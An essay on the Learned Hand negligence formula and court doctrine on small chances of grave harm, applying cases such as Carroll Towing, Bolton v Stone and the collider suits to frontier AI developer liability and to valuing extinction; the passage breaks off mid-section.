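# The Learned Hand negligence test and low-probability catastrophic risks from AI

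## What the Hand test says and how courts use it

Under the Hand test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. The test is named after Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York who wrote it as an algebraic formula in 1947 when deciding who should pay for a sunken barge. American torts casebooks feature the formula prominently, and economists who study law have built a theory of negligence on it.

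Judges developed the test in cases about barges, trucks and hotel rooms. It is harder to apply when the loss is human extinction or deaths on a comparable scale, the probability is small and disputed, and the precaution might be to delay or withhold a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Releasing one means either letting people outside the company use it over the internet while it runs on machines the developer controls, or publishing its weights (the numbers that make it up) so that anyone can download and run it.

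### The barge *Anna C*

The formula comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). On the afternoon of January 4, 1944, six barges lay side by side off Pier 52 on the Manhattan side of the Hudson. The *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was nearest the pier. A tug, the *Carroll*, came to pull out a barge from the row at the next pier, but a line between the two rows blocked its way. The tug's captain told a deckhand and a harbormaster to make sure the row at Pier 52 was safely moored before they removed the line. They readjusted the ropes until they were satisfied, threw off the line and went back aboard the tug.

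The tug had backed away about seventy-five feet when the *Anna C*'s moorings gave way. Wind and tide carried all six barges downriver until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs came to help, and their pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had gone ashore at five o'clock the evening before and had not come back. She tipped over, dumped her flour and sank.

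The tug's side had plainly been careless. The formula arose from a different dispute, which was whether the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, had been careless too and should therefore bear part of its own loss. Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. There could be none, he reasoned, because an owner's duty depends on three things that change with the place and the hour: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Liability turns on whether

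B < P × L.

The right-hand side is the expected loss, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly shifting barges. As for the burden of keeping someone aboard, he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Given the short January days and the wartime traffic, the Second Circuit held that it was fair to require the owner to keep a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had offered an excuse, but the court believed he had made it up. The court did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

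### Breach and the other elements

A negligence plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. The Hand test applies only to breach. *Carroll Towing* itself treated breach and causation separately. The bargee's absence did not cause the barge to break loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest he made about the ropes, so Conners could recover in full for the damage from the propeller. His absence did lead to the sinking, so Conners, the tug company and the line that had chartered the tug each bore a third of that loss.

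A claim against an AI developer would need the same elements. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that under American tort law developers, like everyone else, already owe a general duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it. In one of their examples, researchers assessing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In another, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to help build a worm. They think the developer could plausibly be liable in both cases. However, they found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and they expect difficulty in establishing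 foreseeability and in tracing a particular injury to a particular developer's choices.

The company in the first illustration skipped tighter containment, and the company in the second skipped an evaluation or a safeguard. Each skipped step is an untaken precaution. The plaintiff must name one before a court can apply the Hand test, because without it the court cannot determine B, the burden of the precaution, or how much the precaution would have reduced the risk.

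### One precaution at a time

Read literally, B < P × L compares the cost of a precaution with the entire expected loss. That is correct only if the precaution would eliminate the risk, and few do. The marginal Hand test instead considers precautions one at a time and compares each one's added cost with how much it reduces the expected loss.

As an invented example, suppose a barge and its cargo are worth $100,000, and the barge has a 5 percent chance of sinking in a given year if nobody looks after it. The owner can hire a bargee for the daylight hours, and then a second for the nights.

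| Arrangement | Added cost per year | Chance of sinking | Expected loss | Expected loss removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody aboard | none | 5% | $5,000 | none |
| Bargee by day | $2,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Bargee by night as well | $2,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $500 |

The daylight bargee costs $2,000 and removes $4,000 of expected loss, so an owner who does without him is negligent. The night bargee also costs $2,000 but removes only $500, so an owner who does without him is not negligent, even if the barge then sinks at night with someone else's cargo aboard. The remaining expected loss of $1,000 a year is the residual risk, the risk left after every worthwhile precaution. Negligence law leaves that loss with whoever suffers it. Strict liability would put it on the owner, because it makes defendants pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

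Comparing totals gives a different and worse answer. The two men together cost $4,000, which is less than both the $5,000 expected loss on an unattended barge and the $4,500 of that loss they prevent. On those figures an owner would look negligent for not keeping somebody aboard round the clock, even though the second man costs $2,000 and reduces the expected loss by only $500. In the totals, the net benefit from the first man outweighs the net loss on the second.

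The error can also favor the defendant. Suppose the barge earns its owner $20,000 a year and creates $5,000 of risk. He can truthfully argue that its trade is worth far more than the risk, and he would be right to keep it working if the only way to avoid the risk were to lay it up. But he could have hired the daylight man. The same reply applies to an AI developer that defends a release by comparing the model's total benefits with its total risks, if a smaller step, such as another month of testing, was available and worth its cost. The model's total benefits belong in the calculation only when the untaken precaution is not releasing it at all, because those benefits would be forgone if nobody could use it.

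Dividing B by L gives the break-even probability, which in this example is $2,000 over $100,000, or 2 percent. A precaution that eliminates the risk is worth taking if the risk is above 2 percent, and one that only reduces the risk must lower it by at least two percentage points. The bargee lowers it by four points in daylight and by half a point at night, so only the daylight bargee is worth the expense.

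A precaution can also work by making the harm smaller, so the general form compares B with the amount by which the precaution reduces the expected loss. Hand was imprecise on this point when he discussed the barge. Richard Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, observes that Hand discussed the chance of the barge breaking away and the damage she might do to others, although he had just found that a bargee could not have kept her from breaking away. A bargee could have kept her from sinking afterwards. The probability that mattered was therefore the chance of the *Anna C* springing a leak with nobody there to call for help, which the opinion doesn't estimate, even roughly.

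### What judges and juries do with the formula

Jurors in an ordinary negligence trial rarely hear of the Hand test. California's standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), defines negligence as the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. Jurors must decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the same situation. The instruction does not mention probability, the size of the loss or the burden of precautions.

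Hand had already named his three factors in the Second Circuit's *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940). O'Brien had cut the corner before a covered bridge on a Vermont back road, at fifteen miles an hour and without sounding his horn, and had hit an oncoming car. His passenger sued, but under state law a passenger who had not paid for the ride could recover only if the driver was grossly negligent, so the court had to judge how serious the lapse was. Hand wrote that the care an occasion demands depends on the likelihood of injury and its seriousness, balanced against the interest the driver must sacrifice to avoid the risk. He added that none of these can be quantified in practice, and that the seriousness of the injury and the interest sacrificed generally cannot be quantified even in theory. Deciding how much care was required is therefore a "choice between incommensurables", things with no common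 measure, and the law leaves that choice to a jury as the body most likely to follow commonly accepted standards. His court nevertheless threw out the jury's verdict for the passenger. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1941, in an opinion by Justice Reed, because there was enough evidence of gross negligence for a jury to decide the question.

Two years after the barge case, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand (1949) criticized his own formula even more harshly. A truck doing over fifty miles an hour near midnight had skidded on a frozen patch beside Lake Champlain, and an injured passenger again had to prove gross negligence. Hand restated the formula in new letters and criticized each term. He wrote that care is the only term anyone can ever measure, and that often nobody can measure even that. (This was a change from *Conway*, where he had thought the cost of care unmeasurable even in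 theory.) The possible injuries, he said, vary within limits that nobody can fix even approximately. Statistics might in theory supply the probability, but "they never are" available. The probability also changes with the severity of the injury one has in mind.

A skidding truck may bruise a passenger or kill him, and each outcome has its own probability. The expected loss is therefore the sum of each outcome's probability times its loss, not a single P times a single L. This sum is manageable for a truck, but for a technology that could cause anything from minor damage to irreversible harm on a vast scale, most of the sum may come from an outcome with a tiny probability.

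Hand concluded that attempts to quantify the equation are "illusory", and useful, if at all, for directing attention to whichever factor decides the case. He used it that way himself. The care required and the possible injuries were the same for gross and ordinary negligence, so he looked only at probability. He thought the chance of the truck leaving the road was slight and ruled for the driver.

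The formula gained wider influence through Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago. In "A Theory of Negligence" (1972) and later writings, he argued that the formula captures what courts had always meant by negligence, and that their standard was economic efficiency. On this view, people are careless when they waste resources by declining to spend a dollar that would prevent more than a dollar in accident losses.

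Posner later became a judge on the Seventh Circuit, where he applied the idea in *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (1987). An intruder had pried open the sliding glass door of Dula McCarty's hotel room in Illinois, broken the security chain and attacked her when she came out of the bathroom. She argued that the hotel should have checked that the door was locked, warned her to keep it locked, fitted a better lock, hired more guards (two were on duty for more than 500 rooms), blocked access to the outside walkway from the ground, or kept better control of its keys. The intruder had almost certainly not used the front door, so better control of the keys would not have helped. Posner found that the jury had not been unreasonable in rejecting her other arguments.

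He called the formula the most precise statement of the negligence standard analytically, but not necessarily in practice. The parties had not given the jury the information needed to quantify the variables, and parties ordinarily do not. He also saw conceptual difficulties in putting a money value on personal injury. He expected juries to be "intuiting rather than measuring" the variables for many years to come.

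Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's current summary of this part of the law, is roughly consistent with Posner's concession. Its primary factors for judging reasonable care are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of the harm and the burden of precautions, but it includes no instruction to multiply likelihood by severity.

### Does the formula describe the law?

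Wright thinks even this concedes too much. By his count, the Supreme Court cited *Carroll Towing* once between 1947 and July 2002, in passing. Federal appeals courts cited it 57 times, 25 of them in Posner's own court, and state courts in 23 states cited it 49 times. Hand referred to a balancing test for negligence in only eleven opinions in five decades on the bench, all between 1938 and 1949. On Wright's reading, he never used it to settle a case, even in *Carroll Towing*. Wright thinks the result there depended on the bargee having no honest excuse, and that almost any honest excuse would apparently have cleared him, whatever the size of the risk.

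Benjamin Zipursky, another torts scholar, raises a related objection about juries. A juror who has to picture a reasonably careful person is thinking about how people ought to behave towards one another, which is a different task from working out which precautions save more than they cost.

The economists answer that courts can follow a formula without writing it down. William Landes and Posner, whom Wright quotes, maintained that Hand had only made explicit what negligence had long meant. In *McCarty*, Posner made the same point about Illinois courts, which speak of reasonable care and do not cite the formula. He saw no difference of substance because they consider the same factors in the same relation. Citation counts do little to rebut this argument, since a court that weighs a small burden against a large danger is doing something like the Hand test even if it doesn't cite Hand's opinion.

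Wright has better evidence in two decisions from the same court with very similar facts. In 1948 a scow sank among ice floes in the Hudson while her bargee was away for several hours, and in 1949 a railroad float broke loose with nobody aboard. Both times the court cited *Carroll Towing*, did not mention the formula and found the absence not negligent. An economist could still reconcile these cases with the formula. The court thought the danger from the ice was not evident to a bargee, which lowers P, and floats had no living quarters, which raises B. But without numbers, almost any difference between two cases can be assigned to P or B after the fact, so the economic reading gets little support from being able to explain these results.

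Stephen Gilles, another scholar whom Wright cites, describes the position more mildly as "puzzling". The Restatement, the leading treatises and the courts of most states endorse the balancing test, yet courts keep it out of jury instructions, and many appeals courts make surprisingly little use of it when they review negligence verdicts. That description seems about right. The formula is useful for laying out an argument about breach, but it predicts jury verdicts poorly.

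The dispute matters in practice because the two sides disagree about whose gains count. The Hand test gives a dollar of the defendant's profit the same weight as a dollar of a stranger's loss. Wright argues that courts, like most people, reject this because they think it wrong to impose substantial, foreseeable risks on people who have not accepted them, merely for one's own benefit, even if the gain exceeds the expected loss. Courts often award punitive damages against companies that seem to have reasoned that way. If he is right, a frontier developer whose model endangers people who never chose to use it could not simply count its own revenue as part of B.

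A developer could still argue that its model benefits everyone. On Wright's reading, the drafters of the first Restatement in 1934 meant to protect socially valuable activities from liability for their inherent risks, but only under strict conditions. The risk had to be not too serious, necessary for a benefit that the people at risk or society at large wanted, and clearly outweighed by that benefit. The defendant also had to have reduced the risk as far as was feasible without significantly impairing the benefit. A developer might meet most of these conditions, but a risk of extinction would have to be very small to count as not too serious.

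## How courts have treated small chances of grave harm

Judges have several times had to decide whether a defendant may ignore a danger because it is very unlikely. The best-known cases come from England and Australia. Between them, the courts weighed the same factors as Hand's formula (the chance of harm, its gravity and the cost of preventing it), though they did not use the formula itself.

### A cricket ball and an oil spill

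On August 9, 1947, a batsman at the Cheetham Cricket Club in Manchester hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house. She sued the club for negligence. Lord Porter recounted in the House of Lords' decision, *Bolton v Stone* (1951), that the ball traveled almost 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. Two men who had belonged to the club for over thirty years thought the hit altogether exceptional. Lord Porter believed the evidence proved that six balls had been hit into the road in 38 years.

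Stone argued that even one ball in the road should have warned the club, but the law lords ruled against her. The club knew that a ball might leave the ground and hit somebody, but Lord Porter thought that a remote possibility of injury was not enough and that there had to be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". He said that nobody could safely fly an airplane or drive a car under any stricter rule. English courts still follow the decision. In a later case, a claimant won £16,911.84 at trial, and the High Court considered on appeal whether the trial judge had been wrong to distinguish *Bolton*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that the court reaffirmed *Bolton* in November 2020.

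The result in Bolton v Stone fits the Hand test easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ball hit out of the ground would injure somebody once in 5,000 years and that the injury would cost £50,000. The expected loss would be £10 a year, too little to justify the cost of a higher fence. But Lord Porter didn't do this calculation. He considered only how likely an injury was, so his reasoning doesn't show what the cricket club would have had to do if the same tiny chance had threatened a whole street. Lord Reid, who heard the case with him, thought the seriousness of the injury also mattered. But he would not take into account the difficulty of prevention, and he said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

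Fifteen years later Lord Reid gave the cost of prevention a much larger role in the Privy Council's judgment in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from New South Wales. In October 1951 careless engineers on the *Wagon Mound* had let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were repairing two other ships with welding torches. The wharf's manager saw the oil, stopped the work, asked for advice and was told it was safe to continue. Two days after the spill the oil caught fire, most probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it. The fire did £80,000 of damage to one ship and £1,000 to the other.

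Oil of this kind is extremely hard to light in the open. The trial judge found that the ship's officers would have thought a fire possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances, and he concluded that they could not reasonably have foreseen it. The owners of the wharf had lost an earlier suit over the same fire on that ground. Lord Reid explained that the evidence had been weaker then because the wharf's owners had a reason not to prove that a ship's engineer should have foreseen the fire. Proving it would have invited the reply that their own manager should have foreseen it too, and at the time a plaintiff who shared the blame recovered nothing. The shipowners could argue that the fire was foreseeable without exposing themselves to that reply.

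The Privy Council held the charterer of the *Wagon Mound* liable. Lord Reid said the club in *Bolton* had been entitled to disregard the risk of a ball hitting somebody, which a mathematician could have worked out would happen only once in so many thousand years. But he said a reasonable person would disregard a risk that small only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. The engineers had no such reason. Spilling the oil was an offense, and stopping the spill would have saved money.

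Under the Hand test, B was zero or negative, so the break-even probability was zero and any risk at all should have been enough. Lord Reid still required a minimum probability, since a reasonable person may ignore a danger that is "far-fetched" or physically impossible. He described this minimum without giving a number, and it depends on what someone qualified for the defendant's job would know. The Privy Council asked what a properly qualified and alert chief engineer would have realized, and such an engineer ought to have known that this kind of oil can burn on water.

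An AI developer whose own executives have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction could not plausibly say that the risk would never occur to a reasonable person in its position. Under *Wagon Mound*, it would therefore have to take precautions that cost almost nothing, however remote the catastrophe. The case is much less helpful in deciding whether the developer must take an expensive precaution, such as a six-month delay.

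### Gross disproportion and the British multiplier

British safety law weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk, but favours safety in the comparison. The rule comes from a case in which a section of underground roadway in a mine collapsed and killed a Mr. Edwards as he walked along it. His widow sued the National Coal Board under the Coal Mines Act 1911, and the Board replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the Act imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides secure, and an owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable".

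The Court of Appeal ruled for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defense if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. A mine owner therefore has to take a precaution even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the expected harm it would prevent, which the Hand test would not require. The mine owner also has to prove the disproportion, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove breach.

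Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expresses Asquith's phrase as a number. Its inspectors divide the cost of a precaution by the value of the harm it would prevent. If the result is larger than a "disproportion factor", the company may leave the precaution out. The factor starts at one and rises with the risk. HSE has no fixed formula for it, but describes a rule of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under that rule, the factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

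HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The checklist multiplies the number of casualties by a money value for each (in 2003 prices), by the annual chance of an explosion and by the 25 years.

| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
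| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanently incapacitating injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Under the plain Hand test, the company would have to spend no more than £9,283 to eliminate the risk. HSE thinks a factor above 10 would be unlikely here, and concludes that the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. An explosion would do about £37 million of harm, so a £93,000 precaution would normally be worth taking only if the chance of an explosion over the plant's life were at least 1 in 400. Applying a factor of 10 has the same effect as lowering that threshold to 1 in 4,000, which is the actual chance.

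A tenfold weighting toward safety makes a large difference for a chemical plant whose engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion fairly well, but a smaller one for a danger on which informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. HSE acknowledges a milder form of this problem. It notes that uncertainty is usually greatest for the least likely and most destructive events, and it tells inspectors not to be persuaded when a company's figures exceed the factor by less than their margin of error.

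HSE also says that many deaths in one accident should count for more than the same number spread over many accidents, because people mind the single accident more. It does not expect companies to consider hazards that are not reasonably foreseeable, but it adds that whether an unlikely event such as an earthquake needs attention depends on the consequences. A calculation can never justify a risk that HSE regards as intolerable. The checklist also counts only the costs that fall on the company itself. If a court treated AI that way, a developer could not count the benefits the public would lose as a reason against withholding a model.

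The legal basis for the gross disproportion test has become less secure. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered an employer's duty under an older factories statute. A judge identified by the safety magazine SHP as Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on words that required only what was reasonably practicable. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing it with a plain proportionality test. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the proposal, for which his law firm had lobbied. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, with a consultation by the summer of 2026 and final changes by the end of the year. The government says excessive caution has raised the cost of nuclear power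 without making it meaningfully safer, but insists that any new definition must protect workers and the public as well as the old one did.

### Hand's formula and the Communist Party

These cases involved small chances of losses that were themselves small compared with a national catastrophe. Three years after the barge case, Hand applied his reasoning to a far larger loss. A jury had convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, a 1940 statute that made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. They appealed to Hand's court, arguing that the First Amendment protected their speech.

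In *United States v. Dennis* (1950) Hand wrote that a court must ask whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies as much interference with speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. In the terms of his negligence test, the gravity of the evil is L, its probability is P, and the lost freedom of speech is B. Hand discounted for improbability but not for remoteness in time. He argued that it would be irrational to prevent the earlier of two equally probable evils and tolerate the later one, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. Given the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, he could hardly imagine a more probable danger short of the eve of war, and he upheld the convictions.

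The Supreme Court affirmed in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and Chief Justice Vinson's opinion for four justices adopted Hand's wording. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that the American Communists had almost no following, and he would have allowed the government to punish speech only on plain and objective proof that the evil was imminent. Later critics have objected to multiplying the gravity of the evil by its probability. The violent overthrow of the government is so grave that even after a very steep discount it outweighs any single pamphlet or speech. If the evil is grave enough, the formula permits any restriction, however improbable the danger.

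The Court replaced the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The government can now punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A speaker who is unlikely to succeed is protected no matter how grave the harm would be. The Court still quoted Hand's wording in a different kind of case, *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), when it ruled that a judge could not stop newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confession.

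*Brandenburg* rests on the special value of free speech, and courts might well be more willing to restrain a dangerous AI system than a speaker. But the arithmetic that troubled critics of *Dennis* also applies to AI. If L is extinction, the expected loss can exceed almost any burden, even when the probability is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Asking a court to stop an experiment

A negligence suit normally comes after the damage, and the prospect of paying for it is supposed to make people careful beforehand. Nobody would be left to bring a suit after extinction, so the only remedy that could help is an injunction, a court order forbidding the conduct before it does harm. Negligence is an awkward basis for an injunction because the claim isn't complete until somebody has suffered damage. Plaintiffs who want to stop a danger in advance usually rely on another ground, such as nuisance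 or a statute.

American courts also disagree about how likely the harm has to be. Posner proposed a formula for preliminary injunctions (orders that hold matters still until trial) in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, a Seventh Circuit decision of 1986, and called it a procedural counterpart to Hand's. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>,

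where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants. With extinction in H<sub>p</sub>, even heavily discounted, a plaintiff with a weak case would still get the order. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), on whether the Navy's sonar exercises would injure whales, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must show that irreparable harm is likely, and that a mere possibility is not enough. A plaintiff who says that a machine has a one in a thousand chance of ending the world has conceded that the harm is unlikely.

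In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that CERN, the European physics laboratory, was about to switch on near Geneva. They said that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists at CERN had studied these possibilities and found no danger. The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major federal action.

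The court dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* in September 2008 without considering the physics. The United States had paid for less than a tenth of the Large Hadron Collider and did not control it, so the judge held that there was no major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 on the separate ground that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. It held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. Even if it were, the American government's failure to write an environmental impact statement would not have caused the destruction of the Earth, and an order against that government would not have stopped CERN.

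Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the merits in the same year. A German citizen argued that her government had a duty to act against the experiments. The court replied that, however large the alleged damage, she had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause it, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough. Otherwise, anybody could block research by imagining a large enough disaster. This requirement resembles Lord Reid's floor for far-fetched risks, applied to the largest possible loss. It would rule out a claim with no mechanism, but many claims about AI have one. For example, an expert can describe and test the steps by which a model could help somebody make a pathogen.

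In "The Black Hole Case" (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson took up the question that the American courts had avoided, which was how a judge might have decided the collider suit on the merits. Johnson thought the usual methods would fail. A judge can't check the physics, and the experts who can are mostly particle physicists, whose careers depend on the experiments going ahead. Multiplying the probability of harm by the size of the loss doesn't help either when the loss has no obvious upper limit (Posner had tried this for an earlier collider in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*). Johnson proposed that the judge examine how the assurance of safety had come about, including whether the underlying theory was likely to change, whether the scientists had made mistakes or accepted their colleagues' conclusions too readily, and whether they had something to gain.

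He found reason for unease in how the physicists' safety arguments had changed. They had at first said that colliders of this kind could not make black holes. When new theories suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might, they said that the black holes would evaporate at once. When some theorists questioned the evaporation, physicists argued that if such collisions were dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars long ago. Each argument may have been sound, and the last one is strong because it depends on what has happened to actual stars. But a judge could fairly ask how carefully anyone had tested a conclusion that stayed the same while the reasons for it changed.

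Johnson's method suits AI quite well, since a judge would often have to rely on safety evaluations by the company that wants to release the model. Its serious limitation is that it can show that an estimate of one in a billion deserves little trust, but can't supply a better estimate or settle how much risk would be too much. A judge could find all of Johnson's warning signs in an experiment that is safe.

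### Ignoring risks below a threshold

In *Winter* and *Brandenburg*, as in *Bolton*, a court declined to act on a harm below some level of likelihood. Jonathan Masur, a law professor at the University of Chicago, named and defended this practice in "Probability Thresholds" (2007). A probability threshold is the minimum likelihood a harm must reach, however large the harm, before a decision-maker takes it into account at all. Once a harm passes the threshold, the decision-maker can weigh costs and benefits as usual.

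Masur argues for thresholds because people are bad at judging small probabilities and think vivid dangers are likelier than they are. A small error in the probability hardly matters when the harm is minor, but it greatly distorts the expected loss when the harm is enormous. Someone who mistakes a one-in-a-million chance for one in a thousand will overstate the expected loss a thousandfold. Governments may also exaggerate remote threats to justify what they already want to do, and judges often lack the information to correct them. A threshold excludes from the calculation the cases in which these errors would do the most damage.

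Masur recognizes that a threshold has the drawback of discarding information. If decision-makers could estimate small probabilities accurately, they would do better to weigh every risk by its expected loss. Under a hypothetical threshold of 1 percent, a court would have to ignore a 0.5 percent chance of killing a million people (5,000 expected deaths) but could act on a 2 percent chance of killing a hundred (two expected deaths). Small risks also add up. If developers released a hundred models, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, every release would fall below the threshold, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39 percent.

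Whether Masur's defense of a threshold is persuasive for AI depends on whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk. People can easily overestimate a threat as dramatic as extinction. But a company that profits from a release has a strong incentive to underestimate the risk, and a threshold would make that error worse, because an estimate just below the threshold would exempt the company from weighing the risk at all. Human error therefore justifies a threshold only where people mostly overestimate the risk, and it is far from clear that frontier developers do so when judging their own models.

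None of these courts has had to decide a case in which the chance was small, the loss immense and the precaution expensive. The precaution in *Wagon Mound* cost nothing, the loss in *Bolton* was one person's injury, and the American judges in the collider suits never assessed the risk. No court has set a numerical threshold between a real risk and a far-fetched one, or settled whether that threshold should change as the loss grows. Lord Reid and HSE both suggest that gravity matters, but the worst accident in HSE's example kills twenty people. A court could follow them for a chemical plant and still refuse to multiply a small probability by the population of the world.

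## What loss a court would count when the harm is human extinction

The explosion in HSE's example killed twenty people, and HSE's checklist used a value of about £1.3 million for each life. To apply the same method to extinction, a court would have to choose a value for each life and decide whose lives to count. Depending on those choices, the loss (L) could be $600 trillion, $80 quadrillion or a sum with no upper limit.

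### Everyone now alive

American agencies that write safety rules use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists infer these payments from behavior, such as how much pay police officers would give up for a safer beat, or what people spend on smoke detectors and bicycle helmets. A 2003 paper by Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, described in a Harvard Crimson article on Posner's work, put the median for American workers in their prime at about $7 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that agencies now routinely use $10 million or more.

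Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion, or $80,000 trillion. This figure assumes that a death anywhere counts as much as a death in the United States, that eight billion deaths at once are eight billion times as bad as one, and that extinction destroys nothing of value except the lives of people alive now.

The first of these assumptions is generous. People with less money can pay less for safety, so a world average based on what people would actually pay would be well below $10 million. But in negligence law, the care a person owes doesn't usually depend on the victim's income. Ariel Porat (2011) points out in *Misalignments in Tort Law* that courts award larger damages for injuring a high earner, yet he found no decision that required more careful driving in a rich neighborhood than in a poor one. A court deciding how careful a developer had to be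 would therefore have good reason to value every life equally, although not necessarily at the American figure.

### Posner's lower figure

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, less than a hundredth of $80 quadrillion. According to Parson's review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), Posner doubled the six billion people then alive to allow for future lives and valued each life at $50,000. He used between $2 million and $7 million a life for more likely disasters, but thought the value should fall about a hundredfold when the probability of death is below one in a million.

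Posner had three reasons. Studies of what people pay for safety don't cover risks that small. People tend to ignore very small risks. And the amount people will pay to avoid a risk isn't proportional to the risk when it is large, so it might not be proportional when it is tiny either.

Parson finds none of these reasons persuasive. A lack of data is no reason to choose a lower number, and at $5 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, which a study could hardly detect. People ignore many small risks, but they tend to overestimate those that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and extinction by AI is arguably all three. As for the third reason, standard economic models predict that the value of a life changes when the risk is large but stays constant for risks below about one in a thousand.

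The cut also leads to the strange result that, on Posner's figures, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as costly as killing all of it. He considered an asteroid two kilometers across that would kill 1.5 billion people. Because its annual probability was about 1 in 250,000, he valued each life at $2 million and arrived at a loss of $3 quadrillion.

P in the Hand test already accounts for the improbability of the harm, so reducing L for the same reason discounts the harm twice. It would also let a defendant shrink the expected loss by splitting one risk into several smaller ones. At $5 million a life, a two-in-a-million risk of death is an expected loss of $10 for each person exposed. If a developer spread that risk over four releases, each with a half-in-a-million risk, Posner's figure of $50,000 a life would apply to all four, and the total per person would fall to ten cents.

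Posner used the reduced value only as a lower bound, for the two least likely dangers in his book, and concluded that even this value justified more protection against both. A plaintiff could likewise use $600 trillion as a lower bound to show that a precaution was worth taking, but a developer could not use it as a realistic estimate of the loss.

### Whether the value of one life can be multiplied by everyone

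Nobody could pay $80 quadrillion, because all the household wealth in the world comes to well under $1 quadrillion. A critic could fairly ask whether so large a figure means anything.

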